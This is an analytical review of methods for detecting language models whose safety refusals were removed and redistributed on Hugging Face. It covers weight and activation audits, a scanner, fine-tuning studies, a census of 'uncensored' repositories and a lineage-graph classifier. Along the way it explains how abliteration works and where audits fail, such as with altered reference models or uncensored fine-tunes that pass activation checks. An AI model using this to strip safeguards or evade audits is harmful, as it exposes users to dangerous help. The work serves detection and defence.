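Suppose harmful prompts average 9 along the direction and harmless ones average 1 in the reference, while in the tested model they average 3 and 1. The separation is 8 in the reference and 2 in the tested model, so the activation gap is 2/8, or 0.25. A value near 1 means the tested model still separates the prompts about as much as the reference does, and a value near 0 means the separation has almost vanished.

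The other measurement, which can be called weight concentration, shows how much of the weight difference lies in a single direction. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values. For the difference between two models' versions of a matrix,

weight concentration = largest singular value squared ÷ sum of all the singular values squared.

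If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the result is 9/11, or 0.82. If all three are equal, it is 0.33. An edit that removes one direction from a matrix produces a difference with only one nonzero singular value, so the result is 1. Hurtado averages this number over two matrices in each of the middle layers.

To combine the measurements, the audit expresses each one as a number of standard deviations from the average of a comparison group. Because a low activation gap and a high weight concentration are both suspicious, the audit reverses the sign of the activation gap score and adds it to the weight concentration score. A model whose activation gap is 1.5 standard deviations below average and whose weight concentration is 0.5 above scores 2.

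### How well the audit worked

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. Each test required downloading the full weights, and Hurtado tested 71 models on a single workstation. A separate AI model, Qwen3Guard, judged their answers to harmful prompts and identified 57 models as altered. Hurtado compared these with 37 benign derivatives (26 fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-tuned models).

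The table shows the results. For the last two columns, Hurtado left out one family at a time, set the cut-off using the others, and tested it on the family left out.

| Measurement | AUROC | Altered models found in unseen families | False alarms in unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight concentration | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

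With a cut-off based on all 94 models, the combined score missed 4 of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign ones. Two of those five were merges, and the set contained only nine merges. These numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate in unseen families runs from 3% to 22%.

False alarms would matter more on a real hub, where most derivatives are probably not altered. Suppose 20 of a family's 1,000 derivatives are altered. At the rates in the table, the audit would find 18 of them but also flag about 108 of the other 980, so only one in seven flagged models would be altered. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically.

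### Why each measurement fails alone

The activation gap measures only one direction, so it shows only part of the change when a method of safety removal alters several at once, as some do. It also works poorly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they may decide whether to refuse while reasoning, after the point where the audit reads their activations. Weight concentration stayed high for both kinds of altered model, so the combined score detected them. The four models the score missed were ordinary abliterated models.

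Weight concentration has a different weakness. It shows that someone made a concentrated change, but not what the change did. Hurtado demonstrated this with two controls. In the first, the model was edited in a direction unrelated to the one the audit measures. It still refused, and its activation gap was 0.99, but its weight concentration was 1. In the second, Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 12% to 100%, and its weight concentration was also 1. A researcher relying on the weights alone would record a loss of refusals where someone had restored them. The 37 benign derivatives included no models with strengthened refusals, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on a hub with many such models.

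### The audit needs the right reference

Both measurements compare a derivative with a reference model, so their accuracy depends on the reference. Choosing the wrong one by accident may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the version from before chat training, weight concentration fell from 1 to 0.77, still high enough to detect the abliteration. The edit remained the largest single component of the difference, which also included all the changes from chat training.

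An altered reference model is a much bigger problem. Suppose someone fine-tunes B, the altered model in the earlier example, on cooking recipes and correctly declares B as the parent. The new model separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as B does, so its activation gap is near 1, and the weight difference reflects only the recipe training. The audit would not flag the new model, which has no refusals even though the recipe training removed none. In two tests with an altered relative as the reference, Hurtado got activation gaps of 0.69 and 0.73, and the audit flagged neither model.

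A researcher tracing a lineage therefore needs to compare a model with its true parent to learn what happened in one step, and with a root known to refuse harmful requests to learn what state the model is in. If the declared parent is wrong, as in the cases Ritch found, the comparison can be misleading. Hurtado recommends getting the reference model from its original developer, with a signed hash to prove that the file is genuine, rather than relying on the parent an uploader names. Testing the reference for missing refusals would be a further safeguard, though Hurtado hasn't tried it.

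Even with the right reference, a determined owner who controls a model's weights can defeat the audit.

### A test that needs no reference

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, developed a faster test called AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), which takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. Its first stage measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along a direction in the model's activations. It needs no reference model because it measures this separation in standard deviations. If harmful prompts average 9, harmless ones average 1, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, the separation is 4. Messenger treats models above 3.5 as intact and a score below 2 as a sign that the model has no safety training. An optional second stage compares the model's direction with that of a known clean version.

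Messenger tried AMS on 14 models and gave each one 20 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat model | 5.67 | 57% |
| Uncensored fine-tune of that chat model | 5.45 | 97% |
| Abliterated version of that chat model | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before chat training | 0.69 | 75% |
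| Gemma 2 9B, official chat model | 4.66 | 5% |
| Abliterated version of that chat model | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, official chat model | 1.39 | 95% |

The uncensored Llama fine-tune is the hardest case for AMS. It answered nearly everything, but its internal separation was almost the same as the official model's, and its direction had hardly changed. Messenger measured the separation at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through and found no value below 4. Neither stage of AMS can detect a model like this. A comparison of weights might, since it does not depend on internal activity.

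The abliterated Gemma model also passed the first stage. Messenger counts it as caught by the second stage because its direction differed enough from the original's at most of the layers examined. But at the layer where AMS would normally measure this model, the cosine between the two directions was 0.83 and the separation fell by 15%. Both are within Messenger's limits (a cosine above 0.8 and a change of less than 20%).

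The Llama model from before chat training also scores low, so AMS can show that a model lacks the usual separation, but not whether someone removed it or the model never had it. Similarly, if a derivative of the official Mistral model answers everything, whoever made the derivative may not have removed anything.

Messenger tested each of 14 models using cut-offs set on the other 13, and AMS classified 10 correctly. The measurements were also imprecise because they used only 16 pairs of prompts per concept. Llama 3.2 3B's chat model had a separation of 8.37, above its own 95% confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95. AMS selects the layer and direction that best separate its few prompts, so its scores tend to be too high. On Hurtado's larger set, the first stage detected 35% of altered models in unseen families and the second detected 42%.

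AMS may have an advantage with quantized copies, which Hurtado's benign set did not include. Messenger found that storing the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits changed its separation by at most 4.4%. Weight concentration is probably more sensitive, because rounding changes the weights in many directions. If rounding adds three times as much to the sum of squares as an edit does, an edited model's weight concentration falls from 1 to about 0.25.

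### Where in the prompt to look

The result of an activation test may depend on where it reads the activations, because a model can still recognize harmful requests after it stops refusing them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 fine-tunes they had made from eight chat models using harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

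The researchers trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They then applied it to the fine-tunes without retraining it, and measured how well it separated the two kinds of request at both the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. A chat template is the format a chat program uses to add markers around a user's message, and its final marker shows where the model's answer should start.

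At the end of the request, every fine-tune kept at least 97% of the original separation, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the fine-tunes with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models that answered harmful requests more often kept less separation at this position.

This could explain why AMS missed the uncensored Llama fine-tune. If AMS read the model's activations at the end of the request, the separation would look intact even if the model no longer refused. This is uncertain because Cao and colleagues studied accidental loss of refusals, and Messenger did not compare the two positions. A drop in separation at the end of the template also doesn't prove that a model has lost its refusals. After fine-tuning, a classifier for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also worked less well there, although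 its drop was less closely tied to refusals.

### Pitfalls in asking the model

Because of cases like these, Messenger recommends following AMS with a behavioural test, in which someone gives the model harmful requests and judges the answers. Hurtado's and Messenger's methods both already depend on such tests to establish which models are really altered. But the results vary widely with how the test is done. Messenger found that Llama 3.1 8B's official chat model answered 57% of harmful requests, while Cao and colleagues found that it answered 0.7%. The two studies used different requests and scored the answers differently. Messenger's program searched the first 250 characters of each response for typical refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal in unusual words as an answer. Cao and colleagues had two AI judges read the responses, and the judges agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether a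 LoRA fine-tune had complied.

The chat template can also distort a comparison between a model and its altered copy. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two official models with abliterated versions, using 21,600 share-price predictions to test whether removing refusals changes other behaviour. The abliterated Gemma model came with an older chat template that turned the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, into a garbled list with stray formatting characters. Fafuła noticed this only by checking the exact text that reached each model, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. The abliterated Qwen model's template also differed from the original's but produced identical prompts.

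The same fault could affect a test of refusals, which Fafuła was not measuring. If the system prompt tells a model to decline unsafe requests and the copy receives a garbled version, the copy may answer more of them even if its weights are unchanged. A researcher studying changes to the weights should therefore give both models exactly the same text, while one studying what users will experience should test the copy with the template it comes with.

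Quantization can mislead in a similar way. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła compared an original model with an abliterated one, but different programs had quantized the two. The abliterated model seemed to express less doubt. With unquantized models, the result partly reversed. The abliterated Gemma model reported lower confidence in its predictions, though it still used fewer words expressing uncertainty.

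Some fine-tunes give answers that a judge can't sensibly classify. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some of the models trained on multiple choice replied with a single letter. Llama Guard, an AI model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, classified many of these replies as unsafe. A lineage study that relied on Llama Guard could therefore record a loss of refusals in a model that had merely become useless for conversation.

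Measuring refusal is also different from measuring harm. When Hurtado had a second AI model judge whether the answers from 59 models were harmful, it disagreed with the original judge about four models, three of which had complied without producing anything harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make the answers a model did give more toxic, so a model that still refuses most requests may have become less safe.

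### Accidental loss in published fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how much fine-tuning had weakened the safety of models from the Hub. In January 2026 they found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters tagged as descendants of four small language models. Their final set had 14 models from two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B: the official chat model of each, 11 derivatives, and the Llama model from before chat training.

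They tested each model on five collections of harmful requests and attacks, and gave it a safety score from 0 to 100. The official Llama chat model scored 55.8 and the Qwen one 64.0. The table shows how many points lower the other models scored; a minus sign means the score rose.

| Type of training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Calling functions and tools | 5.7 and 1.1 | −18.5 |
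| Content safety | 14.2 | −0.5 |
| Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | – |
| Step-by-step instructions | −6.2 | – |
| Harmful examples | – | 2.7 |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | 1.9 | – |
| None (model from before chat training) | 17.5 | – |

On average, the Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than the official chat model. The average fall is 3.3 points without the model that had not yet been trained for chat and the one labelled as abliterated. The Qwen models' scores rose by 0.7 points on average. The type of training did not predict the result well, since training on programming had a large effect in one family and a small one in the other. A Llama model trained on a content-safety dataset had one of the biggest falls. The Qwen model trained to use tools became much safer by this measure, but it also refused far more harmless requests.

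The abliterated model fell only 1.9 points, which may mean that its label is misleading or that the test missed a real change. Han and Takahashi used the same system prompt to tell every model to refuse unsafe requests. This made the conditions equal, but people who download these models may not use such a prompt.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Three AI judges each chose between two labels for every answer, and Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict. In a check of 275,966 answers, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. In at least one case, the majority labeled an answer harmful even though it began with an apology and a refusal. Differences of a few points in the table are therefore weak evidence of any change.

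The sample also can't show how common accidental loss is on the Hub. Han and Takahashi kept only models whose cards mentioned training methods or safety, which left 1,298 of the 2,688. They then had an AI model check how well each card described the training, and chose by hand from the best-documented models. They wanted a variety of methods and deliberately included models that someone had made unsafe. Well-documented models may differ from the many with little or no documentation, and 11 derivatives would be too few for a reliable estimate even if chosen at random. A supplementary test of larger models had only four derivatives in each of two families. The average safety score rose by 1.4 points for the Llama 3.1 8B derivatives and fell by 2.3 for the Qwen3.5 27B derivatives.

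Cao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals, because they made the fine-tunes themselves and changed one thing at a time. The table covers the seven chat models they trained with LoRA adapters on all five datasets, three times each.

| Training data | Fine-tunes with weakened refusals, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
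| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

Each fine-tune used only 1,600 examples. With Alpaca and Dolly, the share of harmful requests answered typically rose by 22 percentage points. Training all the weights had a larger effect than training an adapter, and the resulting models answered between 41% and 84% of harmful requests. All three failures with mathematics were in one model, OLMo 2 13B.

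The length of training may also matter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. By the fifth pass, their two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before the training. The researchers scored safety with Llama Guard, so unusual answers may have affected some scores.

Complete records of the training data would not be enough to tell whether a model had lost its refusals. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests answered differed by as much as 26 percentage points. For 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusals and others did not. Two people could therefore fine-tune the same parent on the same harmless data and publish two models, only one of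 which crosses the threshold.

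## The 2025 census of 8,608 repositories labelled uncensored

Testing a model for refusals means downloading and running it, which is impractical for millions of models, so counts of altered models usually rely on the labels uploaders choose. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used these labels to take the first large census of altered language models on the Hub. It covers 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads up to 9 September 2025. The data are good evidence of who distributes these models but much weaker evidence of who removed the refusals.

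### What the search counted

Sokhansanj's program searched model names, tags and cards for 18 terms. Some, such as "uncensored" and "abliterat" (the start of "abliterated"), are labels that people use for altered models. Others are much looser, including "unlock", "unsafe", "freed", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". The program then used a list of rules to remove models that don't write text, such as image generators and speech models. It kept any model the rules could not classify.

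This procedure doesn't check whether a model has lost its refusals. A "roleplay" model may just be good at playing characters, and "jailbreak" or "unsafe" can match a model trained to detect attacks or harmful text. One of the ten accounts with the most downloads also looks like a false match. It belongs to a research group known for medical models, and the search probably included it because the group's name begins with "Freedom", which contains "freed".

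The search also misses altered models whose records contain none of the 18 terms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of uncensored models, says the biggest barrier to studying these models is finding them on a large scale. The census includes some unaltered models and omits some altered ones, so the true number could be above or below 8,608. The program recorded which term had found each repository, and Sokhansanj published the data, so other researchers could recount without the loosest terms.

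The 8,608 labelled repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than two million on the Hub at the time. Their combined downloads were only 12% higher than the 38.4 million of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Testing 20 of the labelled models

To find out whether labelled models answer harmful requests, Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, along with five unaltered models. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided well-known collections of harmful prompts because people who remove refusals may have trained their models on them.

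GPT-5 then graded the answers. An answer counted as compliance if it did what the prompt asked, even vaguely. Refusals, answers to a safer version of the question, and gibberish counted as non-compliance. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The standard deviation was about 12 percentage points in each group, so the 61-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few models. One unaltered model, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%.

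Sokhansanj chose GPT-5 as the judge after labelling 300 answers by hand and comparing the labels with the verdicts of five AI models. GPT-5's verdicts on whether an answer complied matched 99.7% of the labels, compared with 97.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. In an earlier round of grading, which used a judge that matched 89.0% of the labels, the averages were 74.1% and 18.8%. The choice of judge can therefore shift the result by several points, but not enough to change the main finding. Only one person labelled the answers, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

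The 80.0% figure does not measure how often the models give dangerous help. The article gives the number of prompts as 50 but prints 49, and a score of 39% is possible with 49 prompts but not with 50. Of the 49 printed prompts, 23 concern Chinese regulations, 14 concern European ones and 12 concern neither. One of the Chinese prompts asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would call harmful. The results for harmful instructions, which include requests for phishing scripts, are more relevant to safety. The unaltered models complied with almost none of these, while the altered ones complied with more than 75%. The difference was smallest for prompts that asked for biased or stereotyped content.

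The test is also a poor check on the census as a whole. Sokhansanj's selection program favoured large and recent models, and all 20 tested models have at least 14 billion weights. The most common size in the census is about eight billion weights, with roughly 1,750 repositories. Eighteen of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test provides almost no evidence about models that the search found through looser terms. Hurtado's audit showed that even the stricter labels can be wrong.

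Comparing a model with its own parent gives the best evidence of what an alteration did. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 altered models had their original among the five unaltered ones. In the earlier round of grading, compliance was 4% for a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model and 67% for its abliterated version. For the 32-billion-weight chat model, it was 12%, compared with 82% for an abliterated version and 96% for a version that was both abliterated and fine-tuned. The distilled DeepSeek model refused less to begin with, and compliance was 41% for the original and 59% for the altered version.

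The model that complied most often was a merge, and one of its source models was also tested. The merge refused less often than that source model, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that merging can make a model more compliant. But this is a single case, and the merge may have inherited most of its compliance from its altered source model or from others that were not tested.

### A few accounts distribute most copies

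Downloads are heavily concentrated in a few accounts.

| Accounts with the most downloads | Share of all recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Top account | 21.5% |
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

The 60% share belongs to five accounts, as the body of the article shows. The abstract mistakenly attributes it to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65. Before reusing the figures, it is also worth checking the two-page notice about the article that Sokhansanj (2026) published in January.

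The top account has 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total, and mainly repackages models that other people made. Its repositories average about 5,800 downloads each, close to the average of 5,500 for all repositories with download data, so its large share of downloads comes mostly from how many repositories it has. The top 20 accounts host 54% of the repositories. Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams, though Sokhansanj had to infer this largely from their names.

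Hugging Face publishes total downloads for each repository, not the number of people who downloaded it. One person can add to the total every day by downloading the same model to a newly rented cloud computer, and a year of use after a single download adds only one. Download figures were also missing for 837 repositories, and the census doesn't cover copies on other sites. Automated downloads by a few people could explain part of the concentration, but probably not all of it, because the top accounts' shares are so large.

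It is less clear whether altered models are unusual in this respect, because Sokhansanj did not calculate the same shares for ordinary models. Longpre and colleagues found that repackaging is also concentrated across the Hub as a whole.

Sokhansanj suggests that the concentration exists because making reliable uncensored models takes expertise and because users prefer accounts with a good reputation. The explanation based on reputation is plausible, but the need for expertise does not follow from download figures, because an account can be among the most downloaded without ever removing a model's refusals.

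### What repackaging does to the count

At least 4,609 of the repositories, or 53.5%, contain files in GGUF, the format people commonly use to run models on home computers. Converting a model to GGUF requires no knowledge of how its refusals were removed, and a program can convert many models automatically.

Suppose B, the altered model in the earlier example, has 1,000 downloads. Three people convert it to GGUF and keep "uncensored" in the name, and their copies have 3,000 downloads each. The census counts four repositories and 10,000 downloads, 90% of them from the three repackagers, although only one person removed any refusals. The three copies would still be available if the hub took down B alone, and anyone could make new ones from B if it took down only the copies.

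Lambert and Brand excluded repackaged copies, but a study of access has to count them. The census gives conflicting figures for how often people download them. Sokhansanj reports that repositories with quantized models received 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that users strongly prefer full precision. Sokhansanj also reports a total of 2.76 million downloads for GGUF repositories. That is hard to reconcile with the top account's 9.2 million downloads alone, since all of its models in the 20-model test were in GGUF. A chart that Sokhansanj drew from the same data shows a GGUF total of 24.5 million.

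The way the program measured precision probably explains the low figure of 10.1%. It looked for terms such as "4-bit" in a repository's name, tags and settings, and treated the model as full precision if it found none. A GGUF repository often contains several copies of a model at different precisions and lists the precision only in the file names. The program would then have counted downloads of quantized copies as full-precision downloads. If so, repackaged copies are much more popular than the article suggests.

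### Why a family name does not show descent

Sokhansanj assigned each repository to a family by looking for words such as "llama" or "mistral" in its name, tags and settings. This is enough to estimate which companies' models people alter most, but not to identify a model's parent. In the earlier example, R, B and Q would all be assigned to the same family if their names contained the same word, and the result wouldn't show that Q descends from B.

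The families are also broad. Of 4,409 repositories in the Llama group, 4,386 were listed simply as "Llama", without a version number, so the census can't distinguish descendants of Llama 2 from descendants of Llama 3.1. Some may not descend from Meta's models, because other developers have trained models from scratch using the Llama architecture, and "llama" is also part of the name of llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF files. A distilled model can have both "DeepSeek" and "Qwen" in its name, and a merge can combine several families.

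The table shows the families before and after 1 March 2025. It leaves out about 900 of the 8,608 repositories.

| Family and developer | Through February 2025 | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 3,004 (65.7%) | 1,405 (45.0%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 759 (16.6%) | 1,001 (32.1%) |
| Gemma (Google) | 194 (4.2%) | 372 (11.9%) |
| Mistral (Mistral) | 168 (3.7%) | 104 (3.3%) |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 158 (3.5%) | 44 (1.4%) |
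| Other | 287 (6.3%) | 196 (6.3%) |

Qwen's share almost doubled. Sokhansanj suggests that Qwen models attract people because they work well in many languages and come with good instructions for fine-tuning. People may also have begun to use Qwen more for everything. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how Qwen's share of all derivatives changed over the same period.

A family's share can fall even when interest in it does not. The first column covers more than two years and the second only about six months. Uploaders added about 220 Llama repositories a month in the later period, roughly twice the earlier average, even though Llama's share fell by 20 percentage points. They added about seven Phi repositories a month, much the same rate as before. That steady rate gives little support to Sokhansanj's interpretation of Phi's smaller share as a sign that its refusals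 are difficult to remove.

The family counts also can't show which model was altered first, or how many times people removed refusals. The 1,001 later Qwen repositories could come from hundreds of separate removals, or from a few altered models that other people copied, merged and converted. Sokhansanj's program collected the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. Researchers could use these tags to link some of the repositories, though the tags can be missing or wrong.

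### New releases and new altered models

The number of new labelled repositories per month rose most sharply in the second half of 2024. Sokhansanj connects the growth to releases of new open-weight models, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first model that autumn. The article also dates Qwen2 to mid-2023, about a year too early. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj attributes to fewer notable releases.

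Releases and altered models are very likely linked, because nobody can alter a model before its weights are available. Alibaba released Qwen3 in spring 2025, for example, and by September the census included 429 Qwen3 repositories, over 40% of the Qwen repositories from March onwards.

The evidence that releases caused the particular jumps in the chart is weaker. Sokhansanj compared the dates by eye, and companies released so many models in these years that almost any jump would have followed a release. The census also doesn't measure the time between a model's release and its first altered version. A rise could come from more people removing refusals, or from one repackager working through a backlog of older models.

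Deletions are common on the Hub and may make the growth look faster than it was. The census includes only repositories that still existed when the program ran, and older ones had more time to be deleted.

### Why the 2026 counts range from 6,000 to 15,000

Later counts seem to contradict the census, but they cover different things.

| Date | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abliterated models on the Hub, reported by NPR | About 600 |
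| September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 terms, counted by Sokhansanj | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | Abliterated models on the Hub, reported by NPR | Over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with a popular removal tool | Over 6,500 |
| 2026 | Abliterated models in a public catalogue, including repackaged copies | Over 15,000 |

NPR's two figures are the only ones in the table that describe the same label at different times, and they show a roughly tenfold increase in abliterated models. One reason is that new software automates the edit, so it no longer takes an expert. But part of the increase probably reflects a shift to abliteration from other methods. The census dates more than 4,500 labelled repositories to before March 2025, but only about 600 models were listed as abliterated in 2024, so most labelled models at that time must have had some other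 label. According to NCITE research cited by NPR, abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

The July figure comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. It covers more labels than the May figure but is only slightly higher. Many models have more than one of these tags, so adding labels to a search may add few new models. Both figures are below the census total from the previous September, but Sokhansanj also searched the text of the cards and included terms such as "roleplay", which bring in many models that a search for "abliterated" would miss. The lower figures therefore don't mean that altered models became rarer.

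The catalogue reaches 15,000 mainly because its operators try to include every version of every abliterated model, whether edited, fine-tuned or only repackaged. It lists more than 3,600 authors, almost three times the number of accounts in the census, but an author may have only converted a file. The operators report lines of descent six generations long, so some models are probably many steps away from the person who removed the refusals.

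To count how often people remove refusals, a researcher would have to group each copy with the altered model it came from. Grouping can change a total greatly, as it did when Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus grouped forks of the same software project.

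## Using the lineage graph to find altered models that carry no label

A search for labels such as "uncensored" misses altered models whose uploaders don't use them. But such a model's record may still list a parent or training dataset that makes it suspicious. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, published in August 2025, Zilong Lin and colleagues used these connections to classify 17,104 language models from the Hub and counted 11,598 as uncensored.

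### Why a name search misses models

Some uploaders leave the description blank, and others describe only what a model is good at. Lin and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Mistral model whose card doesn't mention whether it refuses harmful requests, but lists an uncensored parent and a training dataset known to contain harmful material. From this, the researchers inferred that the model was uncensored too. When they gave it 55 harmful prompts, it answered 92.73% of them.

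Testing every model this way would take too long. Installing one takes at least 10 minutes, so installing the 700,000 models that the researchers cite for June 2024 would take a single computer at least 13 years. The researchers instead applied what biologists call guilt by association, the principle that a gene of unknown function probably does much the same as the genes it interacts with.

Their graph contains the 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. Arrows lead from each model to the models people made from it, and from each dataset to the models trained on it. Datasets can also have parents, because people combine and filter existing datasets or use a model to write new ones. The graph of Rahman and colleagues has more than 20 times as many points.

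The researchers found 15,732 of their 17,104 models by searching the Hub for 15 terms, such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The other 1,372 came only from searches for the names of mainstream models, from a public directory, or from applications that use them. Even if all 1,372 were uncensored, searching for the 15 terms would still have found 10,226 of the 11,598 models identified as uncensored, or 88%. The graph therefore mainly helped to sort search results and added relatively few models that a search would have missed.

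### Judging a model by its neighbours

The researchers started with 1,218 models that they considered uncensored, 1,218 that they considered safe, and 171 datasets. Their program, UFinder, uses a technique called a graph attention network to classify the rest:

1. An AI model turns the description of each model or dataset, along with its listed parents and training data, into 4,096 numbers that represent the meaning of the text.
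2. For each point in the graph, the program gives every neighbour a raw score for relevance, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each neighbour's numbers by that neighbour's share and adds up the results.
4. A small network turns the sums into probabilities. A model can be uncensored or safe. A dataset can be toxic, stripped of refusals, or neither. The program chooses the most likely answer.

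During training, the program compares its answers with the known labels and adjusts the formulas in steps 2 to 4 to make fewer mistakes.

Suppose someone fine-tunes B, the altered model in the earlier example, on a dataset of harmful answers and publishes the result, X, without a description. Another person publishes a quantized copy of X and describes it as a writing assistant. For simplicity, this example represents each description by a single number, from −1 for text typical of safe models to 1 for text typical of uncensored ones. It also assumes that information passes both ways along an arrow, so X's child (the quantized copy) counts as well as its parent (B). Each row's share is *e* raised to its raw score, divided by the sum of these values over all four rows.

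| Source of information about X | Description | Raw score | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B, its parent | 0.8 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Its training data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Its quantized copy | −0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to 0.60. The final network might turn that into a 90% probability that X is uncensored, even though X's own description is blank. The program uses the neighbours' descriptions here, not their labels, so B would contribute nothing to this sum if its description were blank too.

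### What the program found

Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 (75%) were compressed, nearly all by quantization, which stores an existing model at lower precision. Another 1,620 (14%) came from training or fine-tuning, 744 (6%) were merges and 548 (5%) were direct edits. These figures come from the models' records, and some models fit more than one group.

The total also includes models that nobody altered. Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks safeguards and can produce harmful content, whether or not it was ever trained to refuse. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases from the company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. One of them is the version of Mistral 7B from before chat training, which has 20 million downloads. The study also dates the first 36 uncensored models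 to 2 March 2022, but the Hub lists that date for every model created before then.

The researchers searched five other hubs for the models by name and found a third of them (3,826) on at least one. A lineage graph limited to Hugging Face leaves out these copies, which may remain available if someone deletes the original.

### Why the accuracy figures are too optimistic

Precision is the share of a program's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. UFinder had an average precision of 98.85% and an average recall of 98.86% for models, and 92.50% and 90.62% for datasets. Lin and colleagues calculated these averages by cross-validation. They divided the known cases into five parts, trained UFinder on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

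The test was easier than finding altered models that carry no label. The researchers chose the 1,218 uncensored models using tags and a directory that already described them as uncensored, and UFinder had access to the models' descriptions. It could therefore do well by recognizing the label. The test included few, if any, altered models without one.

A simple keyword search classified 74.18% of the same models correctly. The published averages imply that it found nearly all the uncensored models but also flagged about half of the safe ones. UFinder therefore did better in this test by raising fewer false alarms, and the test can't show whether UFinder finds models that a keyword search misses.

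The safe models all came from companies and other established organizations, and their descriptions all mentioned safety training. None were harmless fine-tunes by hobbyists, so UFinder may partly have learned to tell a company's model card from a hobbyist's. At least one label is also doubtful. The researchers list Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as a false alarm because its description mentions safety training. But this version predates chat training, and its safety score in Han and Takahashi's tests was 17.5 points below the chat model's. Lin and colleagues also counted the equivalent Mistral model as uncensored, so UFinder may have been right to flag this one.

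Cross-validation can also give misleading results when the cases are related. Suppose someone publishes 4-bit and 8-bit copies of B with the same description. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the program only has to recognize a text it has already seen. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) showed in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that splitting related observations at random makes predictions look more accurate than they are. They recommend keeping whole groups, such as a branch of a family tree, out of the training data, though this can be too strict a test if the missing group is unlike all the others. Hurtado tested the audit of activations and weights on unseen families, but Lin and colleagues report no such test for UFinder.

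It is also unclear how much the graph helped. When the researchers removed the datasets from it, accuracy on the models fell only from 98.85% to 98.32%, a difference of about 13 models. They didn't try the same classifier on descriptions alone. An older method that passes known labels along the arrows labeled 86.95% of the models correctly, so the relations contain some information.

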